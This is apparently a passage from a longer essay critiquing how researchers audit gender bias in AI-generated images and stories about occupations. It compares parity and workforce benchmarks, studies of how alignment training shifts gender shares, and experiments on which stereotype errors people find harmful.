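In *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models*, Hammad and Sowah (2025) applied the parity benchmark to DALL·E 3, Meta's Emu, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade. They requested 50 images for each of 30 roles and tested whether each result differed significantly from a 1:1 ratio, and 110 of the 119 results in their table did.

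All four results for nurses are among the 110. On average, 91.5% of the nurses were women, close to the 89.3% in the workforce figures that Singh and colleagues used. But the models differed. Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade drew only women, which exaggerates the real imbalance. Emu's share was 82%, and the average implies 84% for DALL·E 3, so both showed slightly more men than the profession has. The test puts all four results in the same class.

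Using parity as the benchmark lets an auditor criticise overshoot, whereas direction credit rewards it. DALL·E 3 showed women as the majority in 28 of the 30 roles, and 82% of its surgeons were women. That is 32 points from an even split, while the actual profession is 24 points from one. Hammad and Sowah noticed that OpenAI's system was rewriting their prompts and asked whether it was over-correcting.

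But their test doesn't quite match their definition. They define occupational bias as a tendency to reflect gender stereotypes, but showing most surgeons as women doesn't reflect any familiar stereotype. They leave open whether 50:50 or real statistics should be the standard.

A significance test is also a poor measure of how large an imbalance is, because whether a model counts as biased can depend on how many images the auditor collects. The published p-values correspond to samples of 100 images, although the study reports 50. With 100 images, a model counts as balanced if the share of women is between 40% and 60%. With 50, the range would widen to 36% to 64%, and about five of the 110 results would no longer be significant. With 10,000, even a model that showed 52% women would count as biased.

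In *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025) asked three language models for batches of 24 short stories about workers in each of 25 occupational groups. They counted a group as equally represented only if exactly 12 of the characters were women.

The researchers made the request in three ways. In the first, they asked only for stories in which each character had a gender and an ethnicity. In the second, they also asked for equal and balanced proportions. In the third, they had the model explain the imbalances in its first batch, then included that explanation in a new request for balance. The table gives the percentage of occupational groups with an exact 12:12 split.

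| Model | Plain request | Request for balance | Request with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 44 | 64 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32 | 84 | 68 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40 | 44 | 32 |

This is a strange standard because a writer with no gender preference would usually miss it by chance. A writer who tossed a fair coin for each character would get exactly 12 women only 16% of the time, or in about four of the 25 groups, which is lower than every result in the table. The models score higher because they write all 24 stories in one response and can balance them as they go, so the score partly measures how well they keep count.

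GPT-4 Turbo's last result shows how small the failures can be. Women outnumbered men in 17 of the 25 groups but made up only 53.8% of the model's characters overall, so those 17 groups averaged about 13 women out of 24.

Dimgba and colleagues say they preferred equal to proportional representation because it ensures "uniform opportunity", neutralises historical biases and makes underrepresented groups more visible. The point about visibility fits stories well, but the one about opportunity is less clear, since a fictional engineer gains nothing from the part and any benefit would have to reach readers.

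They also set a target of 25% for each of four ethnic groupings. According to the American figures they quote, 13.6% of the population is African American and 6.3% is Asian American, so equal shares are far from population shares. Readers who accept 50:50 for gender because it resembles the population don't have that reason to accept these targets.

### Targets between the workforce and 50:50

An auditor doesn't have to choose either extreme. One compromise is to aim part of the way to parity. If *b* is the percentage of women in the workforce, the target is:

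*t* = *b* + *λ*(50 − *b*)

Setting *λ* to 0 gives the labour benchmark, and setting it to 1 gives parity. Phillips accepts a gradual approach to parity in employment, which would mean raising *λ* over time. Someone who thinks accuracy and balance both matter might keep *λ* between the two permanently, much as Hertweck and colleagues would balance lives saved against equal chances of rescue. They also mention mathematical work on positions between the two worldviews.

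A second option is a minimum share for the minority gender, such as 30%. The table compares these targets, in rounded percentages of women.

| Job | Workforce | Halfway to parity | At least 30% of each gender | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 8 | 29 | 30 | 50 |
| Civil engineer | 22 | 36 | 30 | 50 |
| Scientist | 48 | 49 | 48 | 50 |
| Nurse | 89 | 70 | 70 | 50 |

The halfway target changes the benchmark for every job. It still depends on labour statistics, so the choice of category for "cleaner" still affects the result, but half as much. A minimum share of 30% for each gender needs no statistics and leaves room for differing preferences and chance variation. Emu's scientists, 32% of whom were women, would pass, while DALL·E 3's surgeons and all four models' nurses would fail. An auditor who cares more about women's exclusion than men's could apply the minimum to women only,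 which would leave nurses at 89% women.

Both rules contain an arbitrary number, 30% in one and *λ* in the other. This is less of a drawback than it seems, because setting *λ* to 0 or 1 would also need defending.

A target based on the qualified pool is less arbitrary in principle. For surgeons, the pool would be people with the right medical training. Almost any adult could work as a cleaner, so the target would be close to 50%. But for many occupations, nobody publishes the gender split of the qualified pool, and people could disagree about who is qualified.

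American employment guidelines from 1978 allow some tolerance in a pool-based standard. According to Hertweck and colleagues, an employer may face a discrimination claim if it hires one group at less than four-fifths of the rate for another. If equal numbers of women and men applied, women could make up 44% to 56% of the new recruits under this rule. If only 20% of applicants were women, the range would be about 17% to 24%. Auditors who use 50:50 could adopt a similar band to avoid penalising a batch for having 13 women.

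### The BBC's 50:50 Project

The BBC openly chose parity as the benchmark for the people it invites onto its programmes. According to WAN-IFRA, an association of news publishers, the presenter Ros Atkins launched the 50:50 Project in 2017. Teams join voluntarily, count the women and men in their own content, and share the percentages with the rest of the BBC each month. The BBC's *50:50 The Equality Project* explains that the people counting go by how they perceive each contributor's gender. The counts therefore record appearance, as most image audits do.

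Teams count only the contributors they control. If a male minister resigns, he doesn't count, because the programme can't report the story without him, but the reporter and the experts who analyse the resignation do. The BBC also insists that the project is "not a quota system" (quoted in Internews' *Data as an Engine for Change*) and that the best contributor gets on air regardless of gender. Teams are supposed to reach 50% by widening their lists of contacts.

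This partly answers the objection about qualified candidates. The BBC assumes that there are enough excellent women to invite and that producers haven't been calling them. Where that assumption is wrong, the quality rule takes priority and the programme misses its target.

In October 2020 the BBC extended the project to disability and ethnicity, but did not use equal shares for them. In FIPP's *The BBC 5050 Project*, the BBC's Nina Goswami says that these groups have different targets, and the BBC's *Fair representation beyond gender* says that teams set them to reflect their audiences. This suggests that the 50% target for women also comes from their share of the audience. If so, the target can be justified without showing that the imbalance in a particular profession is unjust.

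The BBC's version of parity is also looser than an occupational audit's because its published principles set no separate target for each profession. A programme could reach 50% women with mostly male economists and mostly female nurses. An auditor who expects equal numbers of women and men in both jobs needs a reason beyond giving them equal airtime.

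## Language models that write more women into male-dominated jobs

Unlike a BBC producer choosing among real economists, a language model invents its workers. Several audits have found that when a request doesn't mention gender, recent models make the worker a woman far more often than in the labour benchmark. *LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024) gives an extreme example from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Men were 1% of its software engineers, compared with 80% in the labour data, and 1% of its lawyers, compared with 61%.

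The same model still wrote 95% to 100% of its butchers, firefighters and construction workers as men, and at least 95% of its nurses and receptionists as women. It reversed the gender majority in some office jobs and exaggerated it in manual and caring jobs. An average over all the jobs would hide most of these differences.

### Tilt and exaggeration in one equation

Suppose women hold 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of four jobs, and two invented models portray them as follows.

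| | Job 1 | Job 2 | Job 3 | Job 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women employed (%) | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| Model A (%) | 5 | 35 | 65 | 95 | 50 |
| Model B (%) | 30 | 50 | 70 | 90 | 60 |

Model A's only error is exaggeration, which can't be seen in its average because the average is correct. Model B adds ten points for every job, which is pure tilt. This makes its average wrong but leaves the gap between the most male and the most female job at 60 points, as in the workforce.

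A straight line can separate the two in this example, but a model with both faults would need to show 105% women in job 4. Auditors avoid such impossible values by working with log-odds:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* + *β*(*w* − *m*)

Here *p* is the share of women among the people shown, *w* is their share of workers in the job, and *m* is their share in a reference job, all as fractions. The intercept *α* sets the height of the curve at the reference job, so it measures the tilt there. The slope *β* sets how quickly the share of women shown rises from male-dominated jobs to female-dominated ones. A slope of about 4 roughly follows the workforce in the middle of the range, and a much steeper one indicates exaggeration. The 2015 image-search audit used this type of curve, and auditors of language models have since used it too.

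### Ten models and 106 occupations

*More Women, Same Stereotypes* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models and found a large tilt toward women in all of them. The researchers asked for the opening of a story about a worker in each of 106 occupations, including the main character's full name. Each model wrote 75 stories per occupation, each in a new session. Software inferred the character's gender from the name, and was right for 98.8% of the 3,000 stories the researchers labelled by hand.

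Women were at least 80% of the characters in 35 occupations, while men reached that level in only five. Across the occupations, the share of women averaged 14 to 29 percentage points above the labour benchmark, depending on the model. Jobs that are fairly mixed or lean slightly male, such as lawyer, often became overwhelmingly female.

The researchers also ranked the jobs from the one with the most women to the one with the most men, and compared that ranking with two others. One came from labour statistics and the other from a 2003 study in which people rated how male or female each job seemed. For every model, the ranking was closer to the ratings than to the labour statistics, which is why the researchers say the stereotypes have stayed the same.

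The difference is consistent but modest. Chen and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's tau, the share of job pairs that two lists put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Across the ten models, tau averages 0.65 for the ratings and 0.56 for the labour data. Ties aside, the models put about 82 of every 100 pairs in the same order as the ratings and about 78 in the same order as the labour data.

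Some of that gap could come from differences in how the two sources categorise jobs. The labour statistics have a single figure for writers and authors, whereas the ratings treat them as two jobs, so the two can differ only in the ratings. The researchers tested whether each correlation differed from zero, but not whether the correlations differed from each other.

A ranking also doesn't show how large the differences between jobs are. A model that made 49% of engineers and 51% of nurses women could reproduce the stereotyped order perfectly and still be almost balanced in both jobs. The order shows that the models still associate some jobs with women more than others. Determining whether that association is weaker or stronger than in the workforce requires the actual shares, and preferably a fitted slope.

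### The evidence on alignment training

Chen and colleagues suspect that the surplus of women came from alignment training, in which developers fine-tune a model on example answers and then adjust it toward answers that people, or another AI model, prefer. To check this, Chen and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model that predates the widespread use of such training. Men were the main characters in 82% of its stories.

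That comparison can't isolate the effect of alignment. GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, is far smaller than GPT-4o, and was trained on a different and much smaller collection of text. It also wasn't trained to follow requests, so it just continues the text of the prompt. Any of these differences might change who appears in a story.

The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI allow a better test, because the institute publishes their training data and the model after each training stage. In *How Far Can Bias Go?*, Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024) generated over three million texts about 220 occupations with three versions of OLMo 7B. The base model, which had no alignment training, portrayed a smaller share of women than the workforce has in most jobs. Fine-tuning on example answers brought the share closer to the workforce's. After further training on an AI model's preferences between answers,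 the final version overrepresented women in most jobs relative to the workforce.

Their main bias score is equivalent to distance from an even split between women and men. The figures below are in percentage points.

| | Base model | After example answers | After preferences as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | 35 | 21 | 25 |
| Architecture and engineering | 38 | 1 | 20 |
| Construction and extraction | 43 | 28 | 23 |
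| Healthcare support | 2 | 25 | 37 |

The preference stage made the model less balanced overall. In engineering, fine-tuning on examples had already produced almost equal shares, and the preference stage then apparently made women a large majority. Construction moved closer to parity at both stages because it started out so heavily male. In healthcare support, the base model was almost balanced, and every increase in women's share made it less so.

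Thaler and colleagues also found a possible mechanism in the preference data, which pairs each accepted answer with a rejected one. Both sets lean male, but the imbalance is 12.8% in the accepted answers and 20.4% in the rejected ones. Training a model to favour the accepted answers could therefore push it toward women, even though women don't outnumber men in either set.

*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* reports that the base model of the newer OLMo 3 already gave women a higher share than the labour benchmark in nearly all of 84 candidate occupations. The researchers then followed 15 of these occupations through three stages of further training. The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model made half the people in a job women,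 those increases would imply that women's share rose to 70%, 73% and 76%.

So alignment training probably raises the share of women, but a model can have a surplus of women without it. This could be because text written by earlier chatbots has entered the data used to train newer base models, though the study didn't test this. The fine-tuning data do little to explain the surplus. Words for women were 7.7% more common in them than words for men, but where the texts mentioned the selected jobs, the worker was usually a man.

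Part of the first jump may also come from a change in prompt wording. Base models can't follow instructions, so in both OLMo studies they received a different prompt from the trained versions. The later stages of OLMo 3 all received the same prompt, but the differences between them are small and their confidence intervals overlap.

The regression in the OLMo 3 study assumes that each stage multiplies the odds of a worker being a woman by the same factor in every job. It therefore measures an overall shift toward one gender but can't detect whether the model exaggerates gender differences between jobs more or less than before. The figures for individual jobs show that their ranking stayed the same, with carpenters and mechanics still the least likely to be women.

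### One gender per job

Many models don't produce a mixed group of characters, even when an average share such as 70% suggests one. Van der Linden and colleagues collected over 1.5 million profiles of workers from OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, requesting each profile in a separate session so that the model couldn't balance one against another. In a typical occupation, DeepSeek and Mistral each gave all workers the same gender, GPT-4 gave 99% of them the same gender, and Gemini gave 89%. Even Gemini gave more than 90% of workers the same gender in 20 of the 41 occupations.

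These figures put the median distance from an even gender split at 50 points for DeepSeek and Mistral, 49 for GPT-4 and 39 for Gemini. The maximum is 50 points, which occurs when everyone in a job has the same gender.

A model with accurate information could still exaggerate gender differences if it always gave the most likely answer. Suppose it has learned that 80% of the workers in some job are women. Choosing genders in that proportion would make about one worker in five a man, but always choosing the more likely gender would make every worker a woman. Across many jobs, this would turn modest majorities into total ones and produce a steep, S-shaped curve when the model's share of women is plotted against the real share. An auditor can't tell from the curve alone whether the model learned an exaggerated stereotype or learned the real figures and then always chose the larger group.

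However, always choosing the larger group can't explain jobs where the majority reverses. In 27 of the audit's 164 combinations of occupation and model, the model's majority gender is the workforce's minority. Twenty of these reversals put women in the majority in a male-dominated job, and seven went the other way. Women are 23% of chefs in the labour data, but all four models made between 59% and 100% of their chefs women. Three of the four also made most of their chemists and doctors women.

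Reversals were rare in manual work. Men were most over-represented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians, while women were most over-represented in professional jobs such as engineer, biologist and author. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest that safety measures in some models may have overcorrected. They link Gemini's ten reversals, the most of any model, to Google's known efforts to make its outputs more diverse. They may be right, but an audit of finished models can't show what caused the reversals.

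### When a reversal moves closer to an even split

Software developers and engineers look like similar cases because both jobs are overwhelmingly male in the workforce and mostly female in Gemini's profiles. Direction credit, which rewards every percentage point of movement toward the minority gender, gives them almost the same large score. The last two columns show one score that stops the credit at 50% and another that counts how much closer the job came to parity.

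| Job and model | Women employed (%) | Women shown (%) | Direction credit | Capped credit | Reduction in distance from parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software developer, Gemini 2.5 | 20 | 85 | +65 | +30 | −5 |
| Engineer, Gemini 2.5 | 15 | 78 | +63 | +35 | +7 |
| Chef, lowest of the four models | 23 | 59 | +36 | +27 | +18 |
| Chef, highest of the four models | 23 | 100 | +77 | +27 | −23 |
| Lawyer, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 39 | 99 | +60 | +11 | −38 |

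On the parity benchmark, Gemini's software developers score slightly worse than the real profession, at 35 points from an even split compared with 30 for the workforce. Its engineers score slightly better than the real engineering profession. The share of women differs by only seven points between Gemini's developers and its engineers. Direction credit reverses their order, ranking the developers above the engineers.

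If women hold *b* percent of a male-dominated job, a model that shows a female majority is closer to parity than the job itself only if it shows fewer than 100 − *b* percent women. The limit is 80% for software developers and 85% for engineers. Doctors are 46% women in the labour data, so their limit is 54%, and almost any noticeable female majority is further from an even split than the profession is.

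These models usually give everyone in a job the same gender, so most would exceed such limits whenever they reverse a majority. The chefs are much better balanced than real chefs when 59% are women, but worse balanced when 100% are, even though direction credit more than doubles.

Someone who wants readers to encounter women in technical jobs may still prefer Gemini's developer profiles to a set with 20% women. But the result is hard to describe as more equal, because men make up a smaller share of the profiles than women do of the profession.

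### Over-represented on average, under-represented at the median

Van der Linden and colleagues report that their models modestly over-represent women on average but under-represent them by 6.1 percentage points at the median occupation. Both can be true because the first result averages the deviations across all occupations, while the second is the value of a fitted curve at a single point.

That point represents an occupation with about 36% women, the median share among the 41 jobs. The pooled curve for the four models predicts about 30% women for such a job, which accounts for the shortfall of 6.1 points. But the curve is steep. The table shows the share of women that the published coefficients imply for jobs at four points in the range.

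| Women employed (%) | 20 | 36 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four models together | 5 | 30 | 73 | 99 |
| GPT-4 | 7 | 47 | 88 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 12 | 28 | 51 | 89 |

The pooled curve crosses the workforce line at about 39% women, just above the share in the median job. The curve shows fewer women than the workforce in jobs below that point and more in jobs above it. For a job that is half women, it implies a surplus of 23 points. If the researchers had used an evenly split job as the reference point, as the earlier image-search audits did, they would have reported a strong tilt toward women.

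The paper reports a downward shift of 7.6 points for Gemini and upward shifts of 6.9 to 10.7 points for the other three models. But for an evenly split job, Gemini's curve is almost exactly right, with 51% women. It falls short for a job that is 36% women because the curve is steep. With a slope this steep, the intercept depends on where the auditor places the reference job, so a report of tilt should include the whole curve or at least two points on it.

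The fitting method matters too. The main results come from robust regression, a common precaution that reduces the influence of outlying occupations on the curve. But some of these outliers are likely to be the male-dominated jobs that Gemini filled with women. The appendix also contains an ordinary fit, which implies the following for Gemini.

| Women employed (%) | 20 | 36 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
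| Gemini 2.5, robust fit | 12 | 28 | 51 | 89 |
| Gemini 2.5, ordinary fit | 22 | 37 | 53 | 82 |

Gemini made 85% of software developers women, yet on the ordinary fit it appears to reproduce the workforce almost perfectly, with no noticeable tilt and little exaggeration. Because the curve describes the average relationship, jobs far above it and jobs far below it can cancel out, as opposite deviations do in a signed average. An auditor also needs to report how widely the jobs scatter around the curve, or the model with the most reversals may look the most accurate.

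The significance tests also switch benchmarks. In the appendix, the *p*-values for the ordinary fits match a test of whether the intercept is zero, which means 50% women on the log-odds scale. This test compares the model with parity, but the paper presents the shift as a difference from the workforce. Tested against the workforce's 36%, none of the four ordinary fits differs significantly at the 5% level, although GPT-4's comes close. Millions of additional profiles would do little to change that, because there are only 41 occupations.

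### How the models describe the women

A count of women engineers does not show how the text describes them. *More of the Same* (Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2025) introduces GAS(P), a method for examining both the count and the descriptions. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 70B for personas and biographies for 63 occupations.

These counts agree with those of the other audits. Women outnumbered men on average, and GPT-4o-mini showed more women than the older GPT-3.5. The increase extended to jobs that women already dominate, which a developer aiming for equal shares would have avoided. It mostly did not reach plumbers, carpenters, technicians and janitors.

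The researchers first generate texts using some requests that specify a person's gender and others that don't. When the request doesn't specify a gender, they use pronouns and titles to assign one to each person. They then find the words that distinguish the women from the men in each occupation, and test whether these resemble the words that appear when the request explicitly asks for a woman or a man. Finally, they compare the words with research on stereotypes.

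For the third step, they represent each word as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses are close together. Let *S* be the distinctive words for women whose gender the model chose, and let *F* and *M* be the distinctive words for women and men whose gender the request specified. The score is:

Δ = *d*(*S*, *F*) − *d*(*S*, *M*)

The distance *d* is the average gap between each word in *S* and its nearest word in the other set. A negative score means the words are closer to those for specified women. The researchers calculate the same score for men whose gender the model chose and expect it to be positive.

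The two scores differed significantly in all three models. On average, the differences were stronger in GPT-4o-mini than in GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o-mini's output included more women. Mickel and colleagues found that words about care, empathy and appearance were more often distinctive of women, and that words about sports such as golf and basketball were distinctive of men. Contrary to stereotype, words about family were more often distinctive of men.

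The score mainly shows that a model describes women similarly whether the user or the model chose their gender. This would also happen if the differences were harmless, so the score alone doesn't establish a stereotype. The argument that the differences are harmful depends on the fourth step, where the researchers judge what the words mean.

If the descriptions are stereotyped, though, adding more women could spread the stereotypes. Suppose 30% of a model's women engineers, but few of its men, have biographies that dwell on how caring they are. Raising the share of women from 20% to 80% without changing the descriptions would earn 60 points under direction credit, but it would also raise the number of women with such biographies from 6 to 24 per 100 engineers.

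The method also leaves out some of the most relevant jobs. To compare descriptions, the researchers needed women and men in the same occupation, so they dropped any occupation in which either made up less than a tenth of a model's texts. This excludes software developers, for example, if a model writes nearly all of them as women.

Models sometimes treat women and men alike on pay. The profiles collected by van der Linden and colleagues included a salary, and for three of the four models the median pay gap across the occupations compared was zero. In the labour data it was $7,592 in men's favour. As with the counts of engineers, these models are wrong by the labour benchmark but better than the workforce by a standard of equality.

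### Results in the other direction

Not every test finds a surplus of women. In a 2026 Chinese-language audit, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 completed sentences about workers in 72 occupations by choosing between the written Chinese words for "he" and "she". Both models chose "she" too rarely overall compared with China's census. For a job split evenly between men and women, the fitted curves put the share of women at 48% for DeepSeek and 43% for Qwen.

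DeepSeek mostly understated women's share in male-dominated jobs. Qwen did this too, but it also exaggerated women's majority in jobs such as accountant, where women make up 73% of workers in the census and Qwen chose "she" 92% of the time. An S-shaped curve fitted both models better than the alternative, as in the English-language audit.

The finding for DeepSeek is weaker than the one for Qwen, because the confidence interval around its 48% runs from 44% to 53%, which includes an even split. The total of 2.88 million answers is also less impressive than it seems, because the researchers turned off the models' usual randomness, so the 1,000 rounds for each job differed only in the order of the questions and options.

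The result still contrasts sharply with the English profiles, in which a closely related version, DeepSeek V3.1, over-represented women. The tests differed in language, country and task, with one forcing a choice between pronouns and the other asking for an invented person with a name and a biography. The written Chinese word for "he" can also refer to someone whose gender is unknown, which may have made it the more natural choice. Whatever the cause, a tilt measured with one prompt in one language shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of a model.

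GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, also shows no surplus of women. *AI, Bias, and Inclusion* (2026) examined 360 of its short narratives and found that 52.2% of the characters were men. Among civil engineers the figure was 77.5%, which the study treats as one of the more pronounced imbalances. But the remaining 22.5% who were women nearly match the 21.8% in the 2025 American workforce, making this one of the most accurate portrayals of engineers in these audits by the labour benchmark.

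The samples were small. Six of the ten civil engineers in narratives generated in Germany were women, compared with none of the ten in those generated in India. Construction workers were 95% men overall and at least 90% men in every region. The study appeared in November 2026, but the model it tested is several generations old, so it is weak evidence about current models.

*When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) includes newer models, among them OpenAI's GPT-5 family. It collected 10,000 personas from each of twelve models and compared the jobs that women and men received, rather than fixing a job and counting genders. Across the models, men more often had jobs in engineering, skilled manual work and finance, and women in design, healthcare, marketing and the media.

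To measure the separation, the researchers took the percentage of men and the percentage of women assigned to each type of job, and added up the absolute differences:

gap = Σ |*male*ᵢ − *female*ᵢ|

Because the percentages are calculated separately for each gender, the total number of women has no effect. A model could make 80% of its characters women and still have a gap of zero if women and men were spread across the jobs in the same way. The gap therefore measures only the separation between women's and men's jobs and excludes the overall gender imbalance that dominates the other audits. The measure has no labour benchmark, so it can't show whether the separation is greater than in the real workforce.

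By this measure, progress varied even within one family of models. The smallest version, GPT-5 nano, separated women and men about as much as GPT-4 did, while GPT-5 mini separated them much more. GPT-5 mini also placed 41% of its non-binary characters in IT and software, whereas most models placed theirs mainly in creative work.

The GPT-5 family and OLMo 3, both from 2025, are the newest models in these audits. Developers have since released several generations, and providers have withdrawn some of the versions that van der Linden and colleagues tested. The direction of the gender skew changed between GPT-2 XL and GPT-4o, and between the first and third OLMo base models, so the figures for engineers and developers in Gemini's output may not describe the models people use now.

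## Which errors people experience as harmful

A scoring rule that penalises counter-stereotypical errors less than others, or gives credit for them, is based on the assumption that they do less harm than errors that reinforce a stereotype. *Measuring Machine Learning Harms from Stereotypes Requires Understanding Who Is Harmed* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct test of this assumption, using a study of how Americans react to mistakes by image-recognition software.

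The mistakes concerned objects, not occupations. If someone searches their phone's photos for "oven" and the software returns a picture of a woman with no oven in it, the error reinforces a stereotype, because people tend to associate ovens with women. The same error on a picture of a man violates the stereotype. Wrongly finding a bowl in a picture of a woman is neutral.

The experiments have an advantage over occupational audits because whether a picture contains an oven doesn't depend on the choice of benchmark. All three results are therefore errors, and they differ only in how they relate to the stereotype.

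### Which objects carry a stereotype

For Study 1, the researchers asked 40 women and 40 men about the 80 kinds of object labelled in COCO, a widely used collection of photographs. Participants said whether American society associates each object with women, men or neither, regardless of their own beliefs. Only 13 objects were stereotypes according to more than half of the participants, including handbags and wine glasses for women, and ties and trucks for men. Nobody chose a gender for 18 of the objects, including the keyboard, which Zhao and colleagues had used as an example of an object that a model linked too strongly with men.

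The statistical measures of bias amplification often linked an object to a different gender than people did. Zhao and colleagues' formula classed ovens, wine glasses and potted plants as men's objects, but participants associated all three with women. In a second, larger collection of photographs, new participants marked 249 of 600 objects as stereotypes. The formula matched participants' choice of gender for 57% of these, and Wang and Russakovsky's revised version for 61%, compared with about half expected by chance. A developer who reduced amplification by either measure could therefore end up with more of the errors that people recognise as stereotypes.

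Occupational audits run a similar risk when they infer stereotypes from labour statistics, as with bill collectors. Wang and colleagues add that such statistics reflect only descriptive stereotypes, about who does a job, and not prescriptive ones, about who ought to do it. An auditor could instead survey people about each occupation before deciding which deviations count as counter-stereotypical.

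Study 2 examined participants' reasons. Some linked an object to a role, for example by saying that women are expected to be in the kitchen while men go out to work. Of the usable explanations for why a stereotype was harmful, 40% were that it excludes people from something and 26% that it pressures them into something. One participant objected to linking women with dining tables because "it makes it looked down upon if a man cooks dinner". If exclusion is the main harm, pictures that break the stereotype are a natural remedy, which the researchers also suggest.

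### No measurable change in beliefs or behaviour

Wang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Pragmatic harm is a change for the worse in how people think about, feel about or treat the stereotyped group. Experiential harm is the self-reported bad feeling that an error causes. An error could cause one without the other, for example by changing people's beliefs without anyone noticing.

Study 3a tested for pragmatic harm in 600 people. Each saw a page of eight search results, five correct and three wrong. Depending on the group, the wrong results reinforced a stereotype, violated it or were neutral. Half the participants saw errors about ovens or bowls, and the other half saw errors about hair dryers or toothbrushes. The neutral page used the same photographs as the reinforcing one and changed only the search word, so the pictures couldn't explain a difference between those two groups.

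Participants then estimated whether women or men use such objects more and who tends to be the homemaker. They rated women's warmth and competence, reported feelings such as respect and pity towards women, and answered questions about sexist attitudes. To measure behaviour, the researchers had them tag and caption pictures, which online workers often do for the makers of such software. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found none of the differences they had predicted.

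This result is weak evidence that such errors are harmless. Three wrong pictures are very few compared with what people see over years, and Wang and colleagues expect any effect to be diffuse and slow. The study could also have missed a small immediate effect, because with 200 people per group, a simple comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. But the result doesn't support unequal penalties on the basis of this kind of harm, so the case for them has to rest on what people report feeling.

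### What women and men reported

In Study 3b, 50 women and 50 men rated on a scale from 0 to 9 how personally harmful they found different errors. The errors involved two objects associated with women (ovens and hair dryers) and two associated with men (baseball gloves and neckties), plus neutral objects for comparison.

Study 4 repeated the exercise with 300 people, 40 stereotyped objects and 20 neutral ones. It replaced the question about personal harm with questions about feeling upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed. The table shows the differences in points on the ten-point scale, with the last column calculated from the other two.

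| | Reinforcing minus neutral | Reinforcing minus violating | Violating minus neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 3b, women | +1.06 | +0.73 | +0.33 |
| Study 3b, men | +0.18 | −0.16 | +0.34 |
| Study 3b, everyone | +0.62 | +0.28 | +0.34 |
| Study 4, women | +0.67 | +0.25 | +0.42 |
| Study 4, men | +0.33 | −0.34 | +0.67 |
| Study 4, everyone | +0.50 | −0.04 | +0.54 |

Women rated reinforcing errors worse than violating ones in both studies. Men showed no clear preference in the first study (−0.16, confidence interval −0.58 to 0.26) and rated violating errors worse in the second, Study 4. These opposite ratings cancelled out in Study 4, so participants on average found the two kinds of error about equally bad (overall difference −0.04, confidence interval −0.13 to 0.05).

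The last column, which matters most for direction credit, shows that both women and men rated violating errors as worse than neutral ones in both studies. If breaking a stereotype made up for some of an error's harm, people should have minded violating errors less than neutral ones. The ratings might justify a smaller penalty for violating errors, at least if women's answers count for more, but they don't support a bonus.

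These differences in ratings are modest on a ten-point scale, and it is not entirely clear what the ratings measure. Participants in Study 3b also rated how harmful each error was to society, and their answers closely tracked those about personal harm. They may have been expressing disapproval of an error as much as reporting that it hurt them.

### Lipstick, neckties and footballs

To understand why men minded violating errors in Study 4, Wang and colleagues ran an unplanned analysis that separated 13 objects people wear, such as lipstick and football helmets, from the other 27. The table shows how much worse participants rated reinforcing errors than violating ones. The second row is calculated from the published coefficients.

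| | Women | Men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects people don't wear | +0.49 | −0.03 | +0.23 |
| Objects people wear | −0.20 | −0.97 | −0.57 |

Men's dislike of violating errors comes almost entirely from the wearable objects. For objects such as trucks and ovens, men had no preference between the two directions of error. Women also rated violating errors as slightly worse when the object was wearable. The shift between the two kinds of object was larger for men (0.94 points) than for women (0.69), but with these sample sizes the gap could easily be due to chance.

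The list of wearable objects also makes the result hard to interpret. Nine of the 13 are associated with women, including lipstick, perfume and brassieres, and four with men. So we can't tell whether people object to any gender mismatch in what someone wears or specifically to femininity in men. Someone who dislikes seeing lipstick attributed to a man may not mind a football helmet attributed to a woman. People may also react differently to male nurses than to female engineers.

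### Should some reported harm count for less?

Wang and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the wearable result. The first is backlash against people who break gender norms. The second is precarious manhood, the idea that men have to keep proving their masculinity and feel anxious when something threatens it. Manhood is "hard won and can be easily lost", according to *MANdatory*, a review of men's part in gender equality. The third is transphobia, a hostile reaction to someone whose appearance doesn't seem to match their gender.

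If either of the last two is right, the researchers argue, developers should give these complaints less weight. Otherwise, a developer trying to minimise reported harm would protect men from being associated with cosmetics, and the software would enforce the norms that make that association embarrassing. The researchers draw on work about epistemic injustice, in which people are wronged as sources of knowledge, and on standpoint epistemology, which holds that a person's social position affects what they can know. On this view, a report of harm is evidence that must be interpreted partly by considering who made it and why.

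The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a condition that the experiments don't establish. Study 4 didn't measure whether the men who objected most felt that their masculinity was under threat or held hostile views of transgender people. Precarious manhood also doesn't readily explain why women tended to respond the same way to wearable objects.

Other research gives some support to the idea that prejudice affects such reactions. In *From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025), participants read short statements written to counter gender stereotypes. Those who agreed more with stereotypes enjoyed the statements less (a correlation of −0.25) and thought them less effective (−0.28). Agreement with stereotypes accounts for only 6% to 8% of the variation in these ratings, so people's dislike of counter-stereotypes depends mostly on other factors.

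Discounting all of these complaints could also exclude some that deserve attention. Suppose a phone labels a transgender man's photographs with "lipstick" and "brassiere". He might be upset because the software seems to deny that he is a man. His rating would look the same in the data as one from a man who finds femininity degrading. A third man might have no objection to lipstick but expect his colleagues to mock him, which would harm him even though they would be at fault.

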